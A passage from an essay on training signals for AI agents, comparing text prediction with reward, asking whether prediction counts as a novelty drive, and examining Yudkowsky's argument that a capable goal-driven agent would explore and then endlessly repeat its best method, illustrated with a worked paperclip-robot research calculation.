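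One likely reason is that a model can get more information from predicting text than from a reward. A reward that marks an answer only as right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, however long the answer is. If the model reads a text of 500 tokens and each has a surprise of 2 bits, its predictions receive 1,000 bits of correction. Not all of that is useful, but the model gets it without having to succeed at anything first.

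Silver and colleagues reply that prediction alone does not tell an agent what to do. They also doubt that a fixed dataset can be enough. Records of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can test its ideas and find what the records lack. AlphaProof, a mathematics program, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

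These replies show what reward can add to prediction, but the model's breadth still came largely from predicting human text. That text reflects what its writers enjoyed, needed and were curious about, so the model benefits from their motives without having to share them. The history of language models is strong evidence that a designer does not have to train on reward alone. It does not rule out reward alone, however, since evolution produced people without any text to learn from.

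### Whether prediction is a novelty drive

The results of training on text don't count as a success for novelty-seeking, even though prediction and curiosity both involve surprise. A surprise term rewards an agent for finding observations to which its model assigns low probability, whereas training on text adjusts the model to make the observed text more probable.

A model in ordinary text training doesn't choose what to read. Its designers select the text, and the training program corrects the model after each prediction. A curiosity reward affects which experiences an agent seeks. If the model chose its own reading and received a reward for how much its predictions improved, that reward would be a novelty term of the kind Schmidhuber proposed.

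Treating each of a language model's predictions as an action and rewarding accuracy would not reward novelty, because the reward would be highest for familiar, predictable text. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent similarly settled on a sequence it could predict perfectly. Language models are therefore evidence against relying on pleasure as the only training signal, but little evidence for rewarding novelty.

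### Whether a capable agent would get bored

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued that if a designer built a highly capable agent that explored only as a means to pleasure, its exploration need not resemble the kind that boredom causes in people. People tire of an activity when it stops teaching them anything. He thinks that evolution gave people boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but that people now value new experiences for their own sake. An agent without that preference would look for better methods only while it expected the search to bring more pleasure than using the methods it already had.

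For example, suppose a factory robot has 100 days to make as many paperclips as it can. It starts at 1 crate a day. It can spend a day on research instead, which raises its daily output by 0.1 crates the first time, 0.05 the second, 0.025 the third, and so on. The first day of research loses 1 crate of production and gains 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 crates over the remaining days. The fourth loses 1.175 crates and gains 1.2, so it is barely worthwhile. A fifth would lose about 1.19 and gain only 0.59. The best plan is to do research for four days and then repeat the same method for the remaining 96.

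Yudkowsky expects a powerful agent with a simple goal to follow this pattern on a much larger scale, investigating for a long time and then endlessly repeating the best method it has found. He also imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever. On his view, an intelligent agent does not necessarily want variety.

The prediction depends on research having diminishing returns. In a world with rivals, changing weather or machinery that wears out, the best method may stop working, so an agent has to keep learning to maintain its reward. Useful discoveries might also take a very long time to run out. The pebble collector could still be improving its quarries and its company long after it had mastered collecting from beaches. Needs that recur at different times also produce some variety, although an agent could meet them in the same way every day.

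A bounded agent might stop looking too soon because it wrongly concludes from its model that nothing better exists, just as the robot that plans one step ahead stays at the 1-point source. A preference for novelty would sometimes lead the agent to test that belief. Boredom could therefore be useful to an agent with imperfect knowledge, even though an ideal agent would not need it.

Repetition does not show a lack of intelligence either. Many people happily play the same racing game or use the same successful business method for years and can still solve new problems. A hedonic agent that had settled into a routine might also be able to respond if its reward fell. But it would have to retain the skills it was no longer using, and neural networks often lose old abilities when trained further on a narrower task.
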